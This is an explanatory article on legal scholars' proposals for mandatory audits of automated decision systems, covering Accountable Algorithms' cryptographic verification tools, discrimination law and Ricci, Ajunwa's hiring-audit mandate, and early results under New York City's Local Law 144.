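# Legal scholars' proposals for mandatory AI audits and verifiable accountability

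## What an AI audit is and why scholars want the law to require one

An AI audit is an examination of an automated system, or of the organisation that builds or uses it, against a standard such as a statute, a technical specification or a measure of bias. An audit mandate is a legal duty to have that examination done. Governments and companies now use software to decide, or help decide, who gets a job interview, a loan, a visa or a tax inspection. Some legal scholars, often writing with computer scientists and engineers, argue that the law should open these systems to outside checking. They disagree about what an audit is, which matters to anyone drafting a statute that requires one.

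People subject to such software usually see very little of it. Ajunwa (2021), in *An Auditing Imperative for Automated Hiring Systems*, describes two applicants whose stories reflect real experiences. A woman applying for a shop job enters her available hours as nine to three on weekdays, while her children are at school. The form returns an error every time, and she gives up. A 53-year-old man finds that the menu for his graduation year goes back only to 2000. Neither has received a rejection, and the system may keep no record that they tried to apply. They cannot tell whether a bug or a deliberate rule blocked them, or how many other applicants it blocked.

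Courts are not well placed to review automated decisions. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) points out that legislators and judges developed their tools to oversee human decision-makers, and that those tools often fail when applied to computers. A lawyer can ask a loan officer for her reasons, but a program has no intent to uncover, and a court must rely on outside experts to determine whether the program applied the rules properly. Even a full account of one person's case would reveal little about discrimination, which can be detected only by comparing many people's cases.

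### From due process to auditing

Under American administrative law, an agency that decides an individual case owes the person notice and a hearing, and an agency that makes a general rule must let the public take part. Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that automated systems both decide cases and make rules, without the safeguards required for either. Such systems were already ending people's Medicaid and food-stamp benefits and barring passengers from flights. Programmers altered rules as they turned them into code, so an agency could apply a policy no official had adopted. The public-benefits systems in Colorado and Texas kept no audit trail (a record of the facts and legal rules behind each small decision), so nobody could reconstruct what had gone wrong.

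A hearing would not necessarily have fixed this. Citron observed that hearing officers tend to presume the computer is right. An expert witness might overcome that presumption, but under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) courts weigh the cost of an extra procedure against its benefit, and she expected them to refuse the request because deciphering a whole system is so expensive. The cost is high and immediate, while the benefit builds up slowly across everyone wronged by the system. She proposed an "inquisitorial model of quality control" to do part of the work of adversarial hearings. Her argument already contains much of the later case for auditing: if examining the system is too expensive for any single claimant, somebody should examine it once on behalf of all of them.

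Citron and Pasquale (2014), in *The Scored Society*, extended the argument to the private sector, where companies score people as borrowers, employees, tenants and insurance customers. Even in credit, which was regulated, the law covered a person's credit history but not how a company derived a score from it. Citron and Pasquale wanted regulators to be able to test scoring systems for fairness and accuracy, and individuals to have a real chance to challenge a score that miscategorized them. Ajunwa counts their essay among the forerunners of her own proposal because it proposed that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, audit consumer scoring. She also cites Paul Schwartz, who called for independent government monitoring of data processing in 1992.

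### Discrimination law and the problem of proof

The legal argument for audits is most developed in employment. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and a claimant can allege either disparate treatment or disparate impact. Disparate treatment means that the employer intended to discriminate or formally applied different rules to different groups. Disparate impact means that a facially neutral practice disadvantages a protected group, and the employer cannot show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), ruling that good intentions do not excuse a test that holds minority applicants back and is unrelated to ability to do the job.

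Both ideas are hard to apply to software. A model that ranks applicants has no motive, but it may rely on a proxy for race, a variable such as home address that closely tracks it. Kroll and colleagues ask whether this is disparate treatment, and whether managers who know that the model produces skewed results intend them. They leave both questions open.

They also see a legal risk for auditors in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven gave its firefighters a promotion exam, minority candidates passed at about half the rate of white candidates, and the city refused to certify the results for fear of a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court held that an employer may take such race-conscious action only with "a strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise face liability. Kroll and colleagues infer that an audit that finds bias after the event may come too late, because the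 correction could itself be unlawful, and that designers should deal with bias beforehand. The law professor Pauline Kim replied, also in 2017, that the law does permit employers to use audits to detect and correct bias, and Ajunwa builds on that reply. The two positions are closer than they look, because the Court faulted New Haven for discarding finished results but expressly left employers free to consider fairness while designing a test. An employer therefore seems to be permitted to revise its software in response to an audit before the next round of hiring.

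Disparate impact is the obvious claim to bring against hiring software because it requires no proof of motive, but the claimant has to establish it with statistics about the other applicants, which the employer holds. Ajunwa cites Michael Selmi's study of the case law, which found the theory a poor fit for almost anything except written tests, and adds two cases about automated hiring. Warren Gladden, an African American man, sued NASA over a résumé-scoring system called Resumix. NASA testified that Resumix took no account of race, gender or age, and in 2011 the court dismissed his complaint for lack of evidence. The testimony concerned what went into the scores, but only the other applicants' results could have shown whether the scores fell unevenly across groups. Alireza Vazirabadi told a Denver hospital on its online form that he was over forty and spoke Farsi. The hospital hired people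 aged 34 and 28, and in 2018 the court found that his allegations rested "solely on conjecture". Neither case is evidence that the software discriminated. Both applicants lost for lack of proof, which the employer would have held if it existed.

Trade secrecy makes the proof even harder to obtain. The law protects commercially valuable information that its owner keeps confidential, and makers of decision software have invoked that protection to avoid disclosing how their products work. Many employers buy their hiring tools and do not know how they work either. Researchers who wanted to test a system from the outside also faced a risk under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking statute, because a broad reading could make it an offence to breach a website's terms of service. Courts were still divided on that reading when Ajunwa wrote. The Supreme Court narrowed the statute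 in June 2021, in *Van Buren v. United States*, which reduced the risk for outside testers but did not change trade secret protection.

Some scholars, as well as vendors, see reasons for secrecy. Kroll and colleagues accept that a lender has a legitimate interest in guarding its underwriting formula, and that borrowers who knew the formula could adjust their behaviour to suit it. An audit offers a way to keep such information from the public while letting an examiner see it. But a company has little reason to let an examiner in if it fears the findings, which is the clearest argument for making audits compulsory.

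### Kinds of audit

An AI audit can be internal, carried out by the company that builds or uses the system, or third-party, carried out by an outside body. Ajunwa reports a disagreement between Meredith Whittaker, co-founder of the AI Now Institute at New York University, and Loren Larsen, then chief technology officer of HireVue, which sells automated assessments of video interviews. Whittaker wanted outside experts, advocacy groups and academics to do the auditing, because nobody could otherwise validate a vendor's claims of fairness. Larsen answered that no company should depend only on an outside firm, since checking the algorithms is a day-to-day job. Both have a point, since insiders have the access and outsiders have less to lose from a bad result. Ajunwa would require both kinds of audit.

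A black-box audit examines only a system's inputs and outputs. Ian Ayres used this method in a study of car dealerships published in 1991, finding that women and minority buyers received worse prices than white men even when they used the same bargaining strategy. In 2015, Amit Datta and co-authors applied it online and showed that changing a user's stated gender could change whether the user saw advertisements for highly paid jobs. Kroll and colleagues note that Datta's team could demonstrate cause and effect but could not identify the mechanism or tell whether the finding would hold beyond their own data. A white-box test, in which the examiner can read the code, gives a better chance of finding the mechanism.

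An auditor may test a system's results or check an organisation's procedures. To test a hiring tool's results, an auditor might compare the shares of women and men it passes to interview. To check procedures, the auditor would ask whether the employer assessed the risks, kept the logs and put somebody in charge. A hospital could hold every document required for its triage software while the software misjudges elderly patients, and a bank with no paperwork could happen to run a fair model. The standard definition in software engineering, "an independent evaluation of conformance of software products and processes" to regulations, specifications and the like, covers both kinds of audit, so a statute that says only "audit" lets the regulated company choose between them.

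### Three proposals, three meanings

*Accountable Algorithms* has seven authors, most of them then affiliated with Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, including Edward Felten, a professor of computer science and public affairs, and Joel Reidenberg, a law professor at Fordham. They ask how an agency or company can prove that it followed procedural regularity, meaning that it decided every case under a rule fixed in advance, even when the rule has to stay secret. They mainly use "audit" to mean a black-box test, which they consider the least powerful of the available methods. They would prefer that designers build systems that produce evidence of their own correctness.

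Law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa, who was at the University of North Carolina when her article appeared, asks how the law can keep automated hiring from shutting out protected groups. She uses "audit" to mean a recurring check of hiring outcomes for disparate impact, and argues that employers already owe applicants a duty of care that includes such audits.

The third work, *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits* (2021), by Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues, is only partly legal scholarship. Most of its twenty authors are engineers, computer scientists and officials, including two NASA researchers and a former chairman of the US National Transportation Safety Board. The legal scholar in the group is Frank Pasquale, co-author of *The Scored Society*. The group writes about safety in fields such as transport, healthcare and financial trading, and deliberately leaves out social justice. They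 cite a survey of 84 sets of ethical principles for AI, 73 of which included transparency, and complain that such principles give no practical help to the people who design or run AI systems. They propose audits modelled on financial auditing. An independent auditor would check whether a company complied with each of a set of written rules, with no partial compliance, and the rules would give effect to three "AAA" principles: risk assessments, audit trails and adherence to local law.

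Suppose an employer uses a program to rank résumés. An auditor as Kroll and colleagues use the term would submit pairs of résumés that differ only in the applicant's name and see whether the rankings change. Ajunwa's auditor would compare how each group of last year's real applicants fared, which requires demographic data and, for people like the woman with the school-hours problem, a record of the applications that the system never accepted. Falco and colleagues' auditor would check whether there is a risk assessment, whether the logs exist, and whether the program meets the legal requirements of the place where it runs. The program could pass all of these checks and still rank one group far below another, if no rule covered that. Because these are different kinds of audit, the criticism of audits in *Accountable Algorithms* applies to relying on outside tests, and largely doesn't apply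 to an audit with full access to internal records.

The three also differ in how much they want the law to require. Ajunwa calls for mandatory audits. Falco and colleagues think that insurers, courts and agencies could all enforce auditing, but they prefer that legislators start with incentives while regulators learn more about the risks. Kroll and colleagues don't endorse a particular liability regime, but they suggest that lawmakers might require companies to use their technical tools, or require those that don't use them to disclose code and data, at least to a court.

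*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) adopts the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, in which one party has an enforceable obligation to explain itself to another, which can question it, judge it and possibly impose sanctions. By this definition, a law requiring audits would not make anyone accountable if no one had to read the reports or act on them.

The drafter of a mandate must therefore decide what a system's records have to prove about its decisions, and whether designers must build in that ability before anyone uses the system, because an auditor cannot examine records that were never made. The law must then specify which outcomes to test, for which groups and how often, what data to preserve, and which findings oblige the company to change something. It must also specify who chooses the auditor, who pays, and who is responsible if a system that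 passed later does harm. How much of this to make compulsory depends on what audits can reliably detect and on what companies have done under existing audit laws.

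## Designing systems so that their decisions can be checked

Kroll and colleagues want designers to build in the means of checking a system from the start. Legal scholars had usually proposed making companies and agencies disclose their source code. Kroll and colleagues call that "a naive solution" to the problem of verification, although they accept that disclosure often helps.

### Why disclosure and outside testing fall short

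Some secrecy is legitimate. If a tax authority published the signs of evasion it looks for, evaders would learn to avoid them. Many decisions also rest on medical or financial records that the law forbids an agency to release.

Disclosing code may also reveal little, because code that wasn't written to be reviewed is hard to review. The Heartbleed bug, a security flaw that put most internet users at risk, sat for two years in code that anyone could read, and the best commercial bug-finding tools missed it. Such tools also have a theoretical limit, since Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will finish running. Rice's theorem (1953) extends this limit to every non-trivial property of a program's behaviour. These theorems rule out a method that works for all programs, but a programmer can still write a particular program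 so that its properties can be proved.

Randomness causes a different difficulty, because the code of a lottery does not show whether the operator ran it only once. Kroll and colleagues point out that an operator could run the lottery many times and announce the result they prefer. The program could properly produce any of those results, so an examiner with the code and the inputs would see nothing wrong.

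Systems also change. Engineers adjust search rankings and spam filters as people learn to game them, and some machine-learning systems update themselves after every decision. The published version may be out of date before anyone has analysed it.

Black-box testing avoids disclosing code, but Kroll and colleagues rank it as the weakest way to examine software. An examiner who can read the code can run the same tests as an outsider, and can also see where the program changes its behaviour and aim tests there. The outsider can try only a small share of the possible inputs, and a good result for one input proves nothing about a slightly different one. If two similar applicants receive different answers, the outsider cannot tell whether the program contains a special rule for one of them or they fall on either side of an ordinary threshold. A manufacturer can also write software that behaves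 well only under test, as Volkswagen did with its engine controls to pass emissions tests.

### Four conditions and four tools

Kroll and colleagues break procedural regularity into four conditions:

- The operator used the same policy for every decision.
- The operator settled the whole policy, and recorded it reliably, before knowing whom it would affect.
- A reviewer who has the policy and the inputs can reproduce each decision.
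- No interested party controls any random input.

An agency can meet all four without publishing its policy. Kroll and colleagues propose four tools for proving that it has done so.

Software verification means proving mathematically that a program has an invariant, a property that holds for every input. Ordinary tests cover only the inputs tested. Airbus has used verification for flight software, and researchers have verified the core of an operating system. In 2017, completely verifying a program was still expensive specialist work, though Kroll and colleagues expected the cost to fall steeply.

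A cryptographic commitment lets an agency keep a file secret and later prove that it has not changed it. In a common version, the agency feeds the file *x* and a random key *r* into a hash function *H*, which turns any file into a short code, and publishes the result, *c* = *H*(*r*, *x*). Nobody can feasibly work out the file from *c*, and the agency cannot feasibly find a different file and key that give the same *c*. If a court later orders the agency to reveal *x* and *r*, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the file is the original. An agency that published *c* in the *Federal Register*, the US government's official journal, could not later replace a discriminatory policy with a neutral one. It could still commit to a meaningless file or lose the key. A court might then assume that the policy would have counted against the agency, as it can when a party destroys evidence, but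 it would not know what the policy had been.

Zero-knowledge proofs deal with that weakness. The agency publishes three commitments: A to its policy, B to the data about one person, and C to the decision in that person's case. It then proves that the policy in A, applied to the data in B, gives the decision in C. Anyone can check the proof, which reveals nothing more about the policy, the data or the decision. If A is the same in every case, the agency applied one policy to everybody. The same technique can prove a property of the policy, for example that a person's credit score would not have changed if the file had recorded the opposite gender. The program calculates the score both ways, and the proof covers both calculations.

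This would help with voting machines. Many American jurisdictions require officials to have voting software certified before an election, but officials have often run updated versions that nobody had certified. With a commitment to the certified version and a proof for each use, an outsider could tell whether officials had switched to another version.

The designer replaces the program's many separate random draws with one recorded number, the seed, from which an algorithm computes all the others. The same seed always gives the same result, so a reviewer can replay the decision. Somebody could still rig the seed. To guard against this, the operator can draw it at a public ceremony, take it from an outside body, or combine numbers from several parties who distrust each other, which makes the result unpredictable as long as one of them chose at random. An employee of the Multi-State Lottery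 Association, which runs games for American states, showed the danger when he installed software on the computer that drew the numbers and used the information it gathered to buy winning tickets. He received a ten-year sentence in 2015.

### Redesigning the visa lottery

Kroll and colleagues apply these ideas to the Diversity Visa Lottery, through which the US State Department in 2017 granted 50,000 permanent-resident visas a year to people from countries that send relatively few immigrants. The department grouped applicants into six regions by country of birth and put each region's applicants in random order. It took winners from the top of each list, up to a number set by a statutory formula, and then screened them for eligibility. Some applicants suspected that the government favoured certain people. Winners could face reprisals from people who took a visa as evidence of secret work for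 American agencies. The department had also made serious mistakes, including initially reporting incorrect results in the 2012 lottery because of programming errors and lax management.

Full disclosure would not have settled the suspicions. The software took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could repeat a draw. Applicants did not want others to know they had applied, and if the department had published anonymous record numbers instead of names, an operator could have assigned the winning numbers to favoured people after the draw.

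A made-up example, not from Kroll and colleagues, shows how much power secret reruns give an operator. Suppose that 1,000 people enter a draw for 50 places, so each has a 5% chance of winning a place. If the operator can run the draw *n* times and announce whichever result they prefer, the chance that a favoured entrant wins at least once is 1 − 0.95^*n*. This passes 95% at 59 runs, which a computer could complete almost instantly, and the announced list would look as random as any other.

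In the redesigned lottery, the State Department would publish a commitment to its software long before the draw, and a commitment to all the applications. It would obtain the seed by a method it could not control alone, such as a public ceremony or a procedure shared with non-governmental organisations. It would then publish the winners with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed software, applied to the committed applications and the seed, produced that list. Repeating the draw would give the same winners. The department would have to commit to the applications before obtaining the seed, because an operator who knew the seed could otherwise rearrange them until a favoured person won. An oversight body would still have to read the code and confirm that it follows the statute.

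Kroll and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the operator might add invented entrants to the list and, if one of them won, give the place to anyone it liked. In the hypothetical draw, an operator who added 100 false entries to the 1,000 real ones could expect them to win four or five of the 50 places, and the zero-knowledge proof would still be valid. Research on secure electronic voting offers ways to exclude such entries, but Kroll and colleagues call the task "technically nontrivial". In hiring, the omission of real applicants matters more. If an online form turns an applicant away before recording the application, as in Ajunwa's example of the mother with school-hours availability, that person never reaches the committed list. The cryptography guarantees only what happens to data after they enter the system, so somebody else has to check how they got there.

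### What lawmakers would have to specify

The visa lottery is an easy case because Congress wrote the rule. Most statutes are vaguer, often deliberately. Legislators may disagree on the details, worry about situations they cannot foresee, or want to leave room for experiment. Courts and agencies normally fill the gaps over time. When software makes the decisions, a programmer fills the gaps first, and the program applies that choice to everyone for as long as it is in use. Kroll and colleagues object that programmers are seldom experts in the policy and do not answer to voters.

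Kroll and colleagues advise legislators to consider writing more specific statutes. A statute could keep a broad standard but also list the properties the software must have, require the developer to make each property provable on review, and state the software's purpose. Agencies could work out the properties with developers and publish them as guidance. A benefits law drafted this way might require an agency to prove that it ignored applicants' nationality and that it can reproduce every refusal from stored data. Kroll and colleagues also suggest sunset clauses, which would force officials to reconsider the software periodically, although they concede that inertia often defeats such clauses.

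Even with a well-drafted list, verification shows only that a program matches its specification, which may be incomplete, foolish or unlawful. An agency could prove that it had applied the same discriminatory rule to every applicant. Kroll and colleagues therefore want courts and other reviewers to keep judging fairness after decisions are made, and they present their tools as a source of reliable evidence for that review.

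### Proofs about machine-learning models

Reviewers can check less when a model learns its rule from data, because nobody writes the rule down in a form that they could compare with the law. The operator can still commit to the finished model and prove that it used that model in each case. But before anyone can prove anything about fairness, policymakers have to choose a property that the model must satisfy. The simplest is that the model does not use race or gender as an input, but Kroll and colleagues regard this as weak because a postcode can reveal much the same information. They also describe a definition that Cynthia Dwork and co-authors proposed in 2012, under which similar people must have similar chances of each outcome. For any two people *x* and *y*, the difference between their outcome probabilities may not exceed *d*(*x*, *y*), a measure of how much they differ in ways relevant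 to the decision. This definition is precise once somebody has chosen *d*, but that choice requires deciding which differences between people should count.

Computation is another obstacle. Kroll and colleagues warned that their methods could be inefficient for some applications, and large language models are a demanding one. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider that proving the full training process of such a model would take too much computation. Instead, the developer commits to the model's weights, the numbers that training has produced, and then proves what score the model reaches on a given set of text sequences. They report that proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, while checking a proof takes less than half a second. The times come from benchmarks of individual operations and include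 only the operations that the system covers. An auditor could use such a proof to confirm a secret model's test score without seeing the weights, but could not be certain what data or methods were used to train it.

The auditor would also need to know that the company serves its customers with the model it committed to. *NanoZK* (2026) describes a way to prove that a committed model produced a particular output. Even GPT-2, a language model from 2019, performs more than 100 million multiplications in a single pass, so *NanoZK* divides the model into layers, proves each layer separately and links the proofs with commitments. The proofs for a twelve-layer model total about 83 kilobytes. But the measurements cover only small components. The largest complete block measured was 128 units wide, compared with 768 in the smallest GPT-2, and the figures for GPT-2 on graphics processors are projections.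 The method is meant for uses that can tolerate a wait of minutes, such as medical or legal decisions and spot checks of logged outputs, and not for live conversation.

Secure hardware is the main alternative to zero-knowledge proofs for live use. A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off part of a processor that can sign a statement identifying the program it ran. It adds far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, but the auditor has to trust the chip and its manufacturer.

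On this evidence, a statute could not yet sensibly require a cryptographic proof for every answer from a large language model. Requiring one for a credit-scoring formula or a simple résumé ranker is more plausible because these systems use a tiny fraction of the computation.

### Discrimination and the dispute over *Ricci*

A proof of this kind would not settle whether a system discriminates. Kim (2017) argues in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* that the causes of bias often lie outside the code, where technical tools cannot address them. A hiring model that learns from the ratings of prejudiced supervisors can fully meet its specification and still reproduce their prejudice.

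Kim tests the argument on two of the remedies that Kroll and colleagues describe. In the first, an employer hires a few randomly chosen candidates whom the model rates poorly, to see whether the model was wrong about them. If the same supervisors rate the new recruits, or if harassment at work holds women back, the extra data will seem to confirm the model's mistake. The second is Dwork's rule that similar people should be treated similarly. Everyone may agree that leadership is relevant to a job, but the employer's measure of leadership may already be biased. Kim adds that definitions of fairness can conflict. If men violate parole more often than women, a prediction tool cannot give both groups the same rates of correct predictions, false positives and false negatives all at once. She concludes that somebody has to examine the actual results for each group.

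Kroll and colleagues would accept much of this, since they too say that fairness often needs review after the event. The sharper disagreement is about what an employer may lawfully do with the findings. Kroll and colleagues read *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the New Haven firefighters' exam case, as possibly barring an employer from correcting an algorithm once it has produced biased results.

Kim calls this a misreading. The "strong basis in evidence" test applies only when an employer has already treated people differently because of race and needs a defence. New Haven had done so by discarding the results of identifiable candidates who had relied on the announced rules. One of them, Frank Ricci, has dyslexia and had hired someone to record the study materials for him. Applicants to a private company have no comparable reason to expect that its ranking software will never change.

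Later cases support her. In *Maraschiello v. City of Buffalo Police Department* (2013), a white officer who had the top score on an old promotion exam sued after the city replaced it, partly to avoid litigation by minority officers. The federal appeals court for New York rejected his claim, holding that adopting a new test was not an adverse action based on race, even if the city wanted more racially balanced results. In *Carroll v. City of Mount Vernon* (2010), a white firefighter lost a similar case after the city let a promotion list expire while its lawyers reviewed complaints about it. Neither case involved software, and Maraschiello had a weak claim because he had not taken the new exam and the job went to another white man.

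Kim has the better argument about changes to future rounds of hiring. But her reasoning does not cover an employer that ranks a group of applicants, sees the racial breakdown and then reorders the same list, which is much closer to what New Haven did. The timing of the test therefore matters for an audit law. An employer that tests its model before ranking real applicants, and again between rounds, can correct any problems it finds without taking a result away from anyone.

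## Requiring employers to audit hiring software

Ajunwa would make such tests compulsory. She bases this requirement on the duty of care in tort law. Anyone who owes others this duty is liable for harm that results from neglecting it.

### From a duty of care to a duty to audit

The law professor David Oppenheimer introduced the idea that an employer can discriminate through negligence in 1993. He noted that the Supreme Court treated some discrimination like an intentional tort, where the claimant must prove motive, and some like strict liability, where motive is irrelevant. He thought a theory based on intent would miss most discrimination, because people often act on stereotypes without knowing it. He saw the beginnings of a negligence standard in cases that let claimants win by showing the employer could have used a less discriminatory selection method. Employers already had similar duties,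 such as keeping the workplace safe and stopping sexual harassment that they knew or should have known about.

Noah Zatz extended the idea in 2009 to harm that starts outside the company. In *Dunn v. Washington County Hospital* (2005), a hospital employee complained that an independent contractor was sexually harassing her, and the hospital did nothing. The federal appeals court held that "the genesis of inequality matters not" if the employer fails to deal with it. The same reasoning would stop an employer from blaming the vendor of its hiring software. Richard Thompson Ford argued in 2014 that courts should stop trying to define discriminatory intent and instead spell out the employer's duty to avoid decisions that undermine social equality. Ajunwa offers audits as one way to define that duty. She reasons that if the duty already exists, a mandate adds no new burden and only specifies how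 employers must fulfil it.

Whether the duty exists is less certain than this suggests. Ajunwa acknowledges that the law has left it largely undefined, and none of the cases she uses to establish it obliged an employer to test a selection method before anyone complained. She also cites a warning from Charles Sullivan, who found that the Supreme Court gave claimants more to prove when it applied tort law's definition of intent in a discrimination case, *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011). An applicant who sued an employer today for failing to audit would be asking the court to make new law. The duty-of-care argument is more convincing as a reason for legislators to pass a statute.

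Ajunwa's practical argument is stronger, and it starts from the employer's control of the evidence. As Sandra Sperino showed in 2005, claimants have to extract large amounts of data through discovery, the pre-trial exchange of evidence, and bear high costs early. Ajunwa has proposed a new legal claim, "discrimination per se", that would make the employer justify an especially suspect practice, such as scoring people on a proxy for race. But even a cooperative employer that bore the burden of proof could not produce the figures if its software had kept no record of the people it rejected.

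### What Ajunwa would require

Large employers would have to audit their own hiring results regularly for disparate impact, much as banks audit themselves. They would also check whether the software's predictions were accurate, because a model can learn accidental patterns in its training data that do not hold for new applicants. Ajunwa expects employers to benefit, because an audit might identify rejected candidates who did very well at other companies, or show that few qualified minority candidates were applying.

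Outside auditors would repeat the audit periodically, in teams of lawyers and either software engineers or data scientists. They would promise to keep trade secrets confidential, so they could inspect a vendor's product without a change in intellectual property law.

Both kinds of audit require each applicant's race, sex and age, which employers typically may not collect during hiring. Ajunwa proposes an electronic version of the "tear-off sheet", a page of demographic questions that employers used to detach from a paper application before the decision-maker saw it. The software would withhold the answers until the employer had made its decision. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, said in an informal 2002 letter that tear-off sheets were lawful. Many online forms already ask these questions, but applicants can decline to answer. Ajunwa would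 make answers mandatory, which would give auditors complete data but take away applicants' choice not to disclose their age or race.

Employers would also have to keep failed applications, including unfinished ones. Ajunwa criticised the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2019, for not requiring this. She recognises that stored profiles can hurt applicants, because an employer might reject someone over a profile from years earlier, or sell the profile to another employer that then rejects them. She calls this danger "algorithmic blackballing" and would require deletion after a set period and heavy penalties for resale. She says that anonymising and aggregating the data easily resolves the conflict between keeping records and protecting applicants. It is harder than that, because an auditor who has only totals by race and totals by sex cannot calculate the results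 for Black women.

Ajunwa wants unions to bargain over which data hiring software may use, what else employers may do with the data, and who controls the resulting profiles. The federal *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978) describe how to validate a selection method by showing that it predicts or measures job performance. A union could take part in that analysis and object if, for example, nobody can show that a video-interview score relates to the job. She concedes that unions seldom negotiate hiring criteria and may lack the technical knowledge to do so. Union membership has also declined, so bargaining could only supplement a statute.

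### The four-fifths rule and the missing applicants

Ajunwa writes that finding disparate impact is "a relatively simple matter" of applying the four-fifths rule from the same guidelines. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, and a result below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact.

A hypothetical example, not from Ajunwa, shows why she wants unfinished applications kept. Suppose 600 men and 400 women try to apply for a job, and the software advances 120 of the men and 56 of the women. The rates are 20% for men and 14% for women, so the ratio is 0.70 and the employer fails the test. If 100 of those women gave up because the form would not accept their available hours, and the system never logged them, the auditor sees 56 successes among 300 women, a rate of 18.7%. The ratio is then 0.93 and the employer passes, even though the software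 advanced the same people.

The rule is only a screening device, and the EEOC has called it "merely a rule of thumb". An employer with a ratio of 0.70 may still have a lawful selection method if it can show business necessity.

### Scope, cost and certification

Ajunwa thought the narrow scope of an audit of HireVue, a video-interview company, might be the best argument against third-party auditing. The Electronic Privacy Information Center complained to the Federal Trade Commission about HireVue in 2019. The company denied wrongdoing but later stopped analysing facial expressions. In January 2021 it announced the results of an audit by O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing. The audit covered only ready-made assessments for candidates early in their careers. It left out the custom assessments that HireVue builds for individual clients to predict job performance, although much of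 the concern was that such models copy the bias in a client's past hiring. The auditor acknowledged that the case it examined was "not necessarily common or representative" of the business, and recommended further work on how the software handles accents and short answers. Ajunwa concluded that outside audits need common standards, and perhaps a government agency to conduct them. A statute would at least have to stop companies from choosing which of their products the auditor sees.

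Ajunwa is less convincing when she says that self-audits should add no economic burden if the software already stores and produces the necessary data. Building the software that way costs money, and staff still have to analyse the results and fix the problems they find. She also leaves out the fees of outside auditors. Her better answer to the objection about cost is that discrimination law does not exist to maximise profits and already imposes some expense on employers.

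Ajunwa describes two versions of her plan for certification. In one, the EEOC would have to certify a hiring platform before anyone could lawfully use it. In the other, a private body would audit employers and let those that pass display a "Fair Automated Hiring Mark", much as the LEED scheme certifies green buildings. Ajunwa worries that industry or a new administration could weaken a government certifier. Her example is a rule requiring employers to report pay by race and gender, which the Obama administration introduced and the EEOC suspended in 2017 under President Trump. She thinks a private certifier would be safer, partly because employers would deal with it voluntarily. But she also says the law should mandate external audits, which would remove that protection because every employer would have to buy one. A legislature could avoid the contradiction by making the audit compulsory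 and reserving the mark for employers that exceed the legal minimum.

### New York City tries a mandate

While Ajunwa was writing, members of the New York City Council proposed a ban on selling hiring software that had not undergone a bias audit in the previous year. The audit would have assessed compliance with the city's whole employment discrimination law, which covers age, disability and many other characteristics. Local Law 144, the version that took effect in July 2023, instead regulates the employers and employment agencies that use the software, and its audits cover only sex, race and ethnicity.

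New York City's AI hiring law requires employers to hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results on their website and notify candidates that they use the software, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day. The law applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, software does so if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgment. An employer that treats the output as one of several equally weighted factors can conclude that the law does not apply.

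For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor reports each group's selection rate and its ratio to the highest group's rate. For a tool that scores candidates, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median. This measure can mislead because employers rarely use the median as their cut-off. If an employer hires from the top tenth, for example, two groups could be equally likely to score above the median while one is almost absent from that tenth.

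The law does not set a minimum ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has complied with Local Law 144, although it may have violated discrimination law, which a different city agency enforces.

### What the published audits show

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues describe an early search of employers' websites that found 13 distinct audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so a missing audit does not prove a violation, a situation the paper calls "null compliance". Of the 386 ratios in the reports, 96% exceeded 0.8. The other 4% amount to about one low ratio per report on average, and employers with worse results may have chosen not to publish. By September 2024 some employers had stopped using the tools, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers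 to Step Back* (2024).

The fullest study is *Auditing the Audits* (2025), by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues. The team, from the American Civil Liberties Union and three universities, spent hundreds of hours looking for audits published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The city kept no public register, so they searched the websites of employers, vendors and auditors. They began saving permanent copies because some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, which covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report they cite, more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant-tracking software, though not all of it falls under the law.

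In 53% of the audits, at least one group's ratio was below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not by sex alone. The auditors also calculated the ratios differently. More than half of the audits contained a ratio above 1, which should be impossible under the law's definition because the highest group's rate is the denominator.

Many audits contained little information about the employer that published them. The law lets an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can rely on an audit that covers few or none of its own applicants. Audits posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to share results for HireVue tools. If one employer set a much higher cut-off than the others, the pooled figures could hide the effect. When real data are insufficient, the law also permits "test data", which 16%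 of the reports used. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so those scores could not show how the software treats people.

Missing demographic data were the most common problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and in several, most applicants' details were unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing data could change a group's selection rate. If *s* of the group's *n* known members advanced, and *x* applicants have unknown details, the true rate lies between *s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*). Both limits assume that all the unknown applicants belonged to the group. The lower limit also assumes that none of them advanced, and the upper limit that they all did.

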